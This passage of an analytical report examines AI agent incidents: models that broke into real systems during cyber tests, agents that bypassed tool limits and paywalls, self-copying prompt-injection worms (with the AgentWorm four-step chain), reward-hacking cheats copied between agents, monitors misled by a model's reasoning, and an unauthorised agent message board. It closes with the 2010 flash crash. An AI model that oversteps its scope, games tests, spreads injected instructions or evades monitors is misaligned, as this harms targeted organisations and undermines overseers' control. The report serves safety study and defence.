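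| The outside organisations | Access to their own systems | There is no intruder | Intrusion alerts, at least at the two that Anthropic reached in July |

All four kinds of unsafe control action occurred. Anthropic started runs when it was unsafe to do so, because a route to the internet was open. Its test software failed to end the Opus 4.6 run when the model asked. In the research model's test, the environment shut down the target after 24 hours but left the run going, so the steps came in the wrong order. Opus 4.7 continued its attack too long, after it had written that the site was real.

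In three of the four incidents, the model turned to outside systems after its assigned task had stalled or become impossible. Anthropic later replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Letting a model end a failed task is a safeguard that is easy to add, although it would probably not have helped with Mythos 5, whose plan still looked promising to it.

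The models were also mistaken about different things. Opus 4.7 was wrong about whether it had permission, and Mythos 5 about whether the internet was real. Anthropic tested this by editing the transcripts and letting the models continue. Adding evidence that the company had existed for years made almost no difference to how often Opus 4.7 acted against it, which fell from 69% of replays to about 67%. A notice on the company's system that access was forbidden reduced this to 23%, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. A warning that "some targets may be real" would therefore have done little to stop Opus 4.7, while a list of permitted targets might have prevented its attack.

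Anthropic suggested in July that stating the scope in the prompt would probably have kept the models off the internet, but its September experiments give some reason to doubt this. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the scope came immediately before its next action, and 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. A run can last nearly 2,000 actions, so a scope statement in the prompt may have lost most of its influence by the end. The experiment is an imperfect test of this, because the model was already pursuing its plan when the reminder arrived, and a limit stated at the start might have led it to choose a different plan.

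Doshi and colleagues' external checks don't weaken in this way. A program could block every connection to an address outside the exercise and stop a run when its target disappears. But these checks depend on correct labels, and "no internet access" was in effect a label that nobody had verified. The test team should therefore try to reach an outside website from inside the environment and cancel the run if the attempt succeeds. Doshi and colleagues similarly say that a company needs some independent proof of the labels on outside suppliers' tools before relying on them.

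Monitors also need evidence that is independent of the model's own reasoning. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews transcripts after a run. When it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, which kept describing the targets as simulated, it flagged about 1% of the model's actions. When it saw only the prompts, the tool calls and their results, it flagged about half. In STPA terms, the monitor that read the reasoning received its feedback through the controller it was supposed to check, so it repeated that controller's mistake. Anthropic says its newer monitors, which can halt a run in progress, catch such behaviour reliably.

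The only quick feedback came from PyPI. Its security systems knew nothing about the exercise and removed a malicious package because it was malicious.

### Restrictions that the models could see

In the break-ins, the models lacked information about what was off limits. In a later set of cases, they met explicit restrictions and usually worked around them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, sorts these cases into four groups. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits in its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

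Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins and says they had minimal effects. It withholds the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to protect their systems, so outsiders can't check this claim. The cases are still informative for a causal model because at least some of them included feedback that was missing from the break-ins, such as a demand for a fee, which indicates that the data is not free to take.

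Some restrictions are ambiguous. A limit in a fetching tool could be a policy or a technical shortcoming, and an agent that has learned to solve technical problems will tend to treat it as a shortcoming. Developers can reduce the ambiguity by having the tool return a reason with each refusal. They would still need to enforce the limit, since a clear reason may not stop the agent. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This removes the hazard from the tests but not from ordinary use, where many agents need the web.

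### A setup error, a misaligned disposition, or both

Some security specialists see the break-ins as ordinary failures of containment. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos the day after Anthropic's July report, McKerchar argues that the lessons are the same as in the Hugging Face case, where long-established security basics decided the outcome. A good deal of evidence supports this view. Separately trained models from three developers broke into real systems from environments built by the same company. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned. CyberScoop also reports that Mythos was tested thousands of times and behaved as intended in most of the tests.

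If the setup was the only cause, the models could stay as they are. The remedy would be to isolate the tests, verify the isolation before each run, list the permitted targets, and have somebody watch the logs.

But a test without this kind of setup error also went wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. ComplexDiscovery, a technology news site, reports that the institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. In the most serious, Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence the maintainers of real open-source software. The attempts failed, and no model escaped its sandbox. The case shows that this kind of behaviour can occur without a false statement about internet access.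 Because the institute had also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, the case doesn't show how the released products would behave.

Comparisons between models support the same conclusion. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person, in 82% of 150 runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33%, and the smaller Sonnet 5 in 12%. All three faced the same kind of faulty exercise, so differences this large must come mainly from the models. The absolute rates are less informative because the software that ran the exercise was set up to provoke bad behaviour. The models that called their surroundings fake were also correct, since the exercise was simulated.

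The best evidence about Mythos 5 itself comes from the transcript replays. If the model attacked because it wrongly believed the internet was simulated, correcting that belief should have prevented the attack. Adding signs of a real internet just before the model committed to the malicious package raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the upload by that route, and even then the model looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

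So Mythos 5's beliefs about whether its target was real did affect its behavior, but only when it was certain. It acted as if the rule were "continue unless the target is certainly real". A careful human tester would do the opposite and stop unless the target was certainly part of the exercise. Adding realistic detail won't fix this, because an agent will often be unsure whether its target is real. If this tendency is the main cause, developers have to train models to stop when they are unsure, and test them on tasks that can't be finished honestly.

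Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the run itself, the model clearly labelled evidence as real in about 1% of actions. Anthropic treats the gap as a sign of bias, but part of it could be reasonable. Unlike the copies, the model in the run had the earlier context, including the statement that there was no internet access, which gave it a reason to doubt that realistic evidence came from real systems.

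Anthropic's September judgement combines both causes. Anthropic calls the configuration error the proximate cause and says that it exposed a second failure, in the models' behaviour. In an attack tree, an AND gate would join an open route and a willingness to use it, so removing either would have prevented the break-ins. This is the most plausible of the three accounts, but an AND gate makes the two safeguards look more independent than they were. The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular opened the route and also weakened the second safeguard, because it made the prompt false and so gave the models their argument for treating real systems as fake.

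Decisions by Anthropic's staff were among the causes of the models' disposition. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 partly on tasks designed to teach respect for boundaries, including some that rewarded the model for accepting failure. It released a version trained without those tasks, because employees found that version much more usable and the safety tests showed only a small difference. Anthropic now calls this a mistake. In a later experiment, a broader set of such tasks reduced the average score for biased reasoning from 4.1 to 2.8, on a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst. The people choosing between the versions, whom a full control structure would include, also lacked feedback, because the safety tests had never included a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real.

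Seven runs led to Anthropic's four incidents, but seven out of the 141,006 runs in the first search is not a rate of misbehaviour, because most of those runs may never have offered a model both an open route and a reason to take it. Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. Its tools for reading a model's internal states found signs of "this is real" in 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 described the environment as simulated in its reasoning, but these tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive. It has released only the Mythos 5 transcript, to protect the organisations in the other cases. METR, an independent evaluation group, has an agreement to examine all four incidents with access to the transcripts and to Anthropic's staff. Neither Meta's nor Google's statements to the press include a comparable analysis of their cases,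 so it is unknown whether their models misread the situation or disregarded it.

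## Injected instructions and cheating that spread from agent to agent

In Anthropic's four break-ins, each model acted alone, and its mistaken reasoning ended with the run. When agents read one another's messages, files or code, one agent's failure can spread to the next. Researchers have traced two ways this happens. In the first, an attacker writes text that makes an agent obey it and pass it on. In the second, which needs no attacker, an agent turns to reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task by cheating on the check instead of doing the work, and its teammates copy the cheat.

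### From self-copying emails to an agent worm

A self-copying prompt is an injected instruction that includes an order to reproduce it. Morris II, one of the early experiments from 2024, involved email assistants that store incoming messages and look them up when drafting replies. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the researchers used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. An assistant that retrieved a poisoned message could copy it into its own reply, along with private details from its user's mail. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. Nobody had to click on anything, but the assistant had to store, retrieve and process the message automatically.

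Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, tested self-copying text on multi-agent systems and found that in most scenarios it worked better than attacks without the instruction to copy. Another 2024 experiment, Agent Smith, used an image that started in one agent's memory and spread through a simulated population as agents met in pairs (described in Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026, *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*).

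These experiments used simulated or much simplified assistants. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, attacked unmodified copies of OpenClaw, the personal assistant in the attack trees above, on an isolated network. Their chain has four steps:

1. An infected agent contacts another agent in a shared channel. It links to a web page, recommends an add-on or pastes the text directly.
2. The receiving agent writes the text into a configuration file that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session.
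3. After a restart, the agent carries out the attacker's command.
4. During ordinary conversation, the agent passes the text to others.

Zhang and colleagues counted a trial as a success only if the last three steps all happened. Across 2,250 trials, the success rate was 63%, ranging from 40% for agents on Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for those on Minimax-M2.5. Malicious add-ons worked best, at 82%, compared with 55% for pasted text and 51% for web pages. An infected agent could make up to three attempts on each target, and on DeepSeek-V3.2 the success rate rose from 54% after one attempt to 78% after all three. A company that tests its agents with a single message will therefore underestimate the danger.

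In chains of up to five hops, pasted text travelled 3.0 hops on average, while add-ons travelled 4.8. An add-on reaches each agent unchanged, but agents tend to reword the text they paste, and this rewording turned a coordinator's order into a colleague's suggestion.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas and instructions that spread by persuasion. They had a language model rewrite candidate texts over many generations and kept the ones that spread best. In one setting, agents met in pairs and exchanged messages, then kept their files but not the conversation. Texts that asked for an action, such as running an installation program, spread at a fairly steady rate from one agent to the next. Agents that saved the text in the file that the software loads into their standing instructions infected the next agent 55% of the time. The rate was 17% for agents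 that saved it elsewhere, mostly because they never tried to pass it on. Step 2 of the OpenClaw chain relies on the same kind of file.

Susceptibility varied widely between models, and more capable models were not always less susceptible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action texts, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, such as a love of whales.

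### Why a fellow agent's message may carry more weight

In an experiment mentioned earlier, attacks that exploited trust between agents succeeded about twice as often as direct prompt injection. *When Child Inherits* (2026) reports another team's similar finding that models resisted an injected request but complied when the same request came from another agent.

OpenClaw agents give a message from any participant in a channel much the same weight as one from their owner, which Zhang and colleagues call "flat context trust". This helps explain why injected text works at all, but explaining why a peer's message works better requires looking at what agents learn in training. Developers train some agents to take assignments from a coordinating agent, since a subagent that questioned every assignment would be of little use. According to Anderson's August 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation,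 *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, OpenAI believes this training played an important role in making its agents defer to one another.

Agents also get little practice with other agents that lie. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent received reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have identified the liar from contradictions, but nobody told it that a source might be unreliable. At the highest rates of lying, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

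A harmful step may also look like work that somebody has already approved. Wu and colleagues at Tencent built 20 scenarios in which an agent takes over a half-finished task. They gave the agent a history that ended just before a prohibited action and told it only to continue. Across four model set-ups, agents caused harm in 0–5% of normal tasks but in 40–95% of these handovers. They also caused harm more often in handovers than when asked directly for the same action, by 5 to 45 percentage points. Five points is only one scenario out of 20, so this second effect is weak for at least one set-up. The study also presented the unsafe history as the agent's own previous work, which is a stronger influence than a message from a named colleague.

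Agents' trust also depends on how the operator describes the channel. When Papadopoulos and colleagues told agents they had joined a social network, the agents became more suspicious and infection rates dropped substantially, even though the texts were the same.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) lists three conditions for this kind of spread: agents pass messages to one another, they share assumptions about whom to trust, and nothing checks messages at the boundary between them. A company can't remove the first condition without giving up the multi-agent system, but it can change the other two.

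### Which defences stop the text, and which stop only its effects

Zhang and colleagues tested three levels of written rules, based on advice that OpenClaw users give one another. General caution reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 55%. Adding a rule to treat outside content as data lowered it to 53%, and an explicit ban on changing configuration files at an outsider's request lowered it to 37%. The strictest rules often failed because they were in the same file as the injected text, and the model treated both as equally authoritative.

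Restricting the commands an agent may run prevented the attacker's command from ever running, but in 70% of trials the agent still saved the attacker's text and passed it on. A company that monitors only for harmful commands would not notice such an agent. OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the whole chain because changes to the configuration file disappeared when the session ended. None of the 82 published configuration files that Zhang and colleagues examined had the sandbox switched on.

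Papadopoulos and colleagues had much better results with a written warning. A short paragraph about ideas that try to spread themselves made agents almost completely immune, even to texts that the researchers had bred to overcome it. Warned agents often persuaded the infected agent to clean up its own files. The wording may explain the difference, since this warning was about the copying itself, whereas the OpenClaw rules were about outside content and configuration. The two teams also used different models and texts, and the malicious add-ons in the OpenClaw tests bypassed the agent's distrust of messages. A warning is worth adding because it takes little effort, but the OpenClaw results are a reason not to rely on it alone. Lee and Tiwari similarly found that tagging messages from other agents helped when they combined it with other defences.

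### Vaid's experiments on copied cheating

In the second chain, the agents pass each other ordinary program code, so no filter for malicious text would catch it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026), a researcher at Harvard Business School, reports 17 experiments. He preregistered each one, fixing its design and analysis before running it. The experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each session once per round. About four in five agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

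Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which contained a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. Under the instructions, agents could not tailor their code to particular tests and had to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test, while a cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer to pass it.

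When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record, which showed each teammate's code from the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, 33% cheated even though the record was still empty. Vaid attributes this to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Among single agents that received the sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that didn't receive it. These two groups also differ in whether the agents worked in teams, but the low rate of cheating among single agents without the sentence supports his explanation.

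Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

For the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents submitted honest code, and the record didn't label any code as accepted. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

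### Assigned conditions and mere associations

Both contrasts, 94% against 4% and 44% against 2%, are associations. Whether a live agent saw a cheat depended on what its teammates did, not on assignment by Vaid, and teammates worked on the same problem. A problem that tempts one agent to cheat probably tempts the others, even if none of them looks at the record.

In other experiments he planted the record himself and changed one feature at a time, so a difference between groups is good evidence that the feature caused it. This table compares the two kinds of result for gpt-5.6-luna.

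| Comparison | Share that cheated | Who decided which agents saw what |
|---|---|---|
| Live teams: accepted cheat in the record, or only honest work | 94% and 4% | The teammates |
| Planted record: one accepted cheat, or none | 96% and 44% | Vaid |
| Planted record: acceptance stands, or an audit reversed it | 96% and 68% | Vaid |
| Team chat: no warning, or a warning from an honest agent | 64% and 21% | Vaid |
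| Networks: a cheating neighbour, or none | 44% and 2% | Mostly the neighbours |

When the record was planted, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate by 52 percentage points, far less than the 90 points in the live teams. The most likely reason for the gap is that the live teams with only honest work had less tempting problems. The rate also rose for other models in the same test. An accepted cheat raised it from 9% to 86% among agents running on gpt-4.1, while those on gpt-5.6-terra went from 17% to 58%.

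The network figures are harder to interpret because Vaid's networks worked on two different problems. On one, all 3,055 agents followed the rule despite the planted cheater. These agents also seldom had a cheating neighbour, so pooling the two problems would widen the gap between 44% and 2% even if no agent ever copied another.

On the other problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, but 11% of the 191 live agents in a network is about 21, so most of the early cheats probably had another source. A separate experiment suggests one possible source, since 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did when the record was empty. The planted honest agents may therefore have started some of the cheating, because neighbours could see from their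 correct code that honest work would not pass.

### Why rejecting the cheat helped so little

Vaid had expected agents to copy a cheat because the system had accepted it. The audit result shows that acceptance did matter, but 68% of agents still cheated after reading that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 (34%) also cheated. This rate doesn't measure how much the reviewer helped, because almost every agent saw the same verdict and Vaid had no comparable group without a reviewer.

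A cheat in the record suggests to the next agent that cheating is allowed and shows it how to cheat. If the cheat is marked as rejected, it no longer suggests permission, but the next agent can still see the method, which in these tasks passes a test that no honest program can pass. In his first experiment, Vaid showed single agents a working cheat without saying who wrote it or whether it had been accepted, and the number that cheated rose from 4 to 12 out of 60. He has not yet tested the obvious remedy, which is to delete rejected cheats from the record.

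There is also good evidence that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission to cheat. When Vaid removed the sentence about how acceptance works, the number of agents that copied the cheat fell from 81 to 68 out of 84. Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, though such reasoning can omit the real causes of a model's behavior. Vaid also measured activity inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale where 1 corresponds to being told that cheating is allowed. The accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35, but the margins of error overlap.

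Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. When agents could see an unlabelled cheat, 20% still cheated after one warning in the team chat. When the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% still cheated after the same warning. A second warning helped further. When an unlabelled record of six teammates included one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two. The same kind of notice had almost no effect when it appeared as a note in the record instead of a chat message.

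Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more on new work. When given a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting a new conversation for each task would therefore have removed most of the effect.

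### A second study with a different order of models

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Meta, trained small open models with rewards for passing tests until the models learned to tamper with the testing software. They then gave the models' code to agents that had not had this training, as examples from other tasks.

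With ten examples from the most influential source, Claude Opus 4.7 tampered with the tests in 84.9% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. This is nearly the reverse of Vaid's result, where OpenAI's models copied and Anthropic's did not, although the two studies used different model versions and different cheats. Vaid's instructions forbade the cheat outright, while the trick that spread best in Hu and colleagues' tests was a settings file that looks like a normal part of a test suite. GPT-5.5 was also less resistant when its first attempt had failed and it could revise its code, producing a cheat in 24.9% of cases with ten examples. A company therefore can't assume that a model that resisted cheating in one study will resist it elsewhere.

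The tampering also spread through plans written in ordinary language, which clean agents then turned into code. A separate agent that reviewed each submission blocked most of the cheats but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers did worse when they could see that the code had passed the tests. Anthropic's monitor similarly did worse when it could read the reasoning of the model it was checking.

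### New cases per case

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by the average number of new cases that each case causes. The same measure works for both chains. If *n* is the number of agents that read an affected agent's output, and *p* is the chance that a reader adopts the behaviour and passes it on, then:

*R* = *n* × *p*

Suppose, for illustration, that three agents read each case's output and each has a 0.4 chance of adopting it. *R* is then 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, so the number of cases grows. Starting from one case, the tenth generation adds about six new cases, which brings the total to about 32, including the first. With two readers, *R* is 0.8, and the spread dies out after about five cases, again including the first. That total is 1/(1 − 0.8), the same sum as for a feedback loop in a causal map.

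An operator can therefore reduce either the number of readers or the chance of adoption. Going from three readers to two has the same effect, on average, as lowering the chance of adoption from 0.4 to about 0.27. But chance still matters a lot in any single case. With three readers who decide independently, each with a 0.4 chance of adoption, a single case dies out about 56% of the time, so a team learns little if it plants one case in a test and sees nothing happen.

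Zhang and colleagues calculate *R* for OpenClaw agents on Minimax-M2.5 as 5 × 0.84 = 4.2. The 0.84 comes from their trials, but the five contacts are an assumption. With one contact per agent, *R* would be below 1 for every model they tested. Their calculation also counts only agents that ran the attacker's command, but agents can pass on the text without running it. If a company blocked all such commands, the formula would give an *R* of zero. Agents would still pass on the text in 70% of cases, so the actual *R* would be 5 × 0.70 = 3.5.

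Whether *R* is above or below 1 can depend on the layout of the network. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports *R* for false statements instead of instructions. Without any defence, it was 0.86 when agents formed a ring and 1.21 when a few agents had very many links. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' team of six coding agents, ideas spread poorly if the infected agent could message only one other agent, because they rarely survived being passed on a second time. Vaid found somewhat more cheating in networks with random links (34%) than in clustered ones (26%), but he had too few networks to be confident of the difference.

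### Where the simple model fails

The formula assumes that each case reaches a fixed number of readers once, and that *p* stays the same. Shared memory breaks the first assumption. If 200 agents read a shared entry and only 2% adopt it, that entry still produces four new cases. The entry also outlasts the agent that wrote it, so resetting all the affected agents won't end the spread, though deleting the entry might.

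Agents running on identical models can fail in the same way without copying each other. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same time gave part of their project exactly the same name. Someone who saw only the result could easily mistake it for imitation. Averages across different models can also mislead. Suppose half the agents run on a model that adopts a cheat 80% of the time and half on one that never does. If two others read each agent's work, the average adoption rate gives *R* = 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. But if agents exchange work only with others on the same model, *R* is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 among the susceptible half, and the cheat grows there. Wu and colleagues handle this with a table of separate rates for each pair of models.

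Agents also become more or less likely to adopt an instruction or a cheat as it passes from agent to agent. Pasted instructions lost authority as OpenClaw agents reworded them. But in some of Hu and colleagues' chains, agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro added comments that justified the cheat, the comments became more persuasive with each hop, and the cheat spread further.

Hu and colleagues also account for honest work, which the simple formula ignores. In their chains, each agent sees *k* examples of code that passed the tests. Let *θ* be the chance that an agent cheats after seeing exactly one cheat among them, and *u* the chance that it passes honestly when it sees none. While cheats are rare, the share of cheats among passing code changes at each hop by a factor of:

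*R* = *k* × *θ*/*u*

With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, again as an illustration, *R* is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.6, if agents can solve 80% of the tasks, and honest solutions crowd out the cheat. If they can solve only 30%, *R* is about 1.7 and the cheat takes over, even though the chance of copying is the same. In Vaid's experiments, *u* was effectively zero because no honest program could pass. His tasks are therefore close to the worst case, and copying should be less common in teams with solvable tasks and sound tests.

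### The two chains side by side

| | Injected instructions | Copied cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Start | An attacker's message, web page or add-on | An agent that can't pass a check honestly, or doesn't try to |
| What passes between agents | Instructions, including an order to copy them | A working method, often with a sign that the system accepted it |
| Why the next agent adopts it | It takes the text for a legitimate instruction | It can pass the check |
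| How it moves on | The agent sends it to others | The agent leaves its work where others read it |
| Where to cut the chain | Review of add-ons, checks on messages between agents, configuration files that agents can't change, a sandbox | Correct tests, hidden tests before acceptance, early warnings, a fresh conversation for each task |

Limiting what each agent can read might help with both chains because it reduces *n* in each, but the team then loses some of the shared knowledge that makes it worth having.

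### Laboratory swarms and deployed systems

The best-documented case outside an experiment is OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026. Wu and colleagues cite an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, which found that roughly 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 took part in the attack. Anderson quotes one agent's reasoning that it should continue because of "peers doing it". This resembles what happened in Vaid's teams and is similarly hard to interpret. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have attracted misbehaving agents more than it made agents misbehave. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these tests.

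Evidence from public networks is more reassuring. Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for self-spreading ideas on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts, but none spread very successfully. They also built a local imitation of the site, where their breeding method failed to produce a text that spread through posts alone. Unrelated posts diluted the message, and agents distrusted strangers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their own tests left out the other traffic that real channels carry and the possibility that people might notice something odd.

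A company's internal system may resemble the laboratory experiments more closely than Moltbook does. It is likely to run many copies of one model, which share code and have reason to trust one another. Anthropic expects agents in the wider world to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and developers.

Companies may also be wrong about which of their agents can communicate. Wu and colleagues examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents. In one, the widely used mini-SWE-agent, two supposedly separate test environments could exchange data over a network the software connected them to by default. Switching off the network stopped this. In the Hugging Face case, according to Anderson, OpenAI cleared the agents' original message board without detecting it, and the agents eventually set it up again.

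## The 2010 flash crash: a cascade among automated traders

Automated systems can trigger one another without exchanging messages, because one system's changes to a shared environment become another's input. The best-documented case predates today's agents. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares lost about 1,000 points, most of them in four and a half minutes, and then regained almost all the loss in the next fifteen. No news explained the fall, and it could have happened even if every program involved had worked as its owner intended.

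### From one sell order to shares at one cent

Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated together. They released their findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Their account centres on the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, quote the main steps and add details from the trading records:

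1. The market was already fragile. Prices were unusually volatile, and there were fewer orders than normal to trade against.
2. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
3. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within moments, absorbed some of the contracts at first. Shortly before the pause, they quickly resold about 2,000 of them.
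4. Other traders bought cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares or funds, which carried the pressure into the stock market.
5. Buyers disappeared. By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the quantity at the start of the day.
6. A safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its earlier level.

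The pause stopped the cascade in the E-mini, but the selling had already spread to other markets, and some shares kept falling after the E-mini began to recover. Shares in the consulting company Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 at 2:50 (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*). Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

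### Two feedback loops and a five-second pause

The first loop comes from the way the fund's program set its pace:

more automated selling → more resale among fast traders → more trading volume → more automated selling

A contract that five traders pass around adds to the volume five times, although nobody new wants to own it. Let *m* be the number of times each contract from the program changes hands, including the first sale, and assume that all other trading stays the same. Compared with a program that sold 9% of the other trading alone, this one sells faster by a factor of:

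1/(1 − 0.09*m*)

If every contract goes straight to a long-term owner, *m* is 1 and the factor is only 1.1. The factor rises to about 2.2 if each contract changes hands six times, and to 10 if each changes hands ten times. At twelve times, the selling never settles at a steady rate. These values of *m* are illustrations, but they show how a 9% limit that looks cautious can fail when the program's own sales add to the volume it measures.

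The second loop runs through the price:

falling price → stop orders and departing buyers → fewer buy orders to meet each sale → falling price

A stop order is a standing instruction to sell once the price drops to a set level. In the last half second before the pause, the E-mini fell 12.75 points on sales of only 1,100 contracts. The final 6 points of that drop took five milliseconds and came from stop orders for about 400 contracts.

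CME's safeguard is meant to stop this second loop. It pauses trading when stop orders would push the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was 6 points. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place, so no new price could trigger more stop orders. Trading then restarted with an auction. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with letting buyers return. The safeguard is very unlikely to have been aimed at the first loop, because the pause lasted only five seconds and the program measured volume over a minute. The program had also sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by then, so prices recovered even though the original cause of the selling remained.

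CME Group credited the recovery to the pause, its own safeguard, but Aldrich and colleagues are less sure. They found that reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund arrived later and later as the crash began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system started to label the reports as late, and the recovery followed immediately. Perhaps traders had stopped buying because they distrusted the data, and came back when they could tell which prices were old. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation preliminary and accept that the pause may have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient.

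### Why complete trade records did not settle the cause

The joint report attributes the crash to a large order in an unsettled market. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit".

Kirilenko and colleagues examined the role of high-frequency traders using a record of every E-mini trade over four days, covering more than 15,000 accounts. They classed 16 of these accounts as high-frequency traders. Those accounts responded to price changes in the same way during the crash as on the three days before, so a change in their behaviour is unlikely to have started it. They also never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb an order for 75,000. They may still have made the crash worse, because quick resale that does no damage on a calm day can do a lot when buyers are scarce. The paper is not fully independent of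 the official account, because all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors and the joint report drew on an early version of their analysis.

Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, point instead to the links between markets. They give what they call suggestive evidence that the trading which normally keeps the prices of futures and shares in line broke down, so the fund was selling only to the buyers in one market.

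In 2015, US authorities named another suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from London. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to give a false picture of supply and demand. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program's orders made up 20–29% of the sell side of the E-mini order book that day. Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. He admitted that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders, which is a weaker claim than having caused the crash. He cancelled the program's orders at 2:40 p.m. New York time, about a minute before the steepest fall began, so any effect they had must have come through buyers who had already left. The judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, after what the Los Angeles Times'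 *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) describes as extraordinary cooperation with the government.

Aldrich and colleagues examined every order in the book, to the millisecond, as well as completed trades. Sarao's program kept its orders several price steps away from the best offer. The researchers found that imbalances between buy and sell orders that far from the best prices had little or no relation to later prices. They consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, though they can't rule out that some trading programs watched for such imbalances and withdrew.

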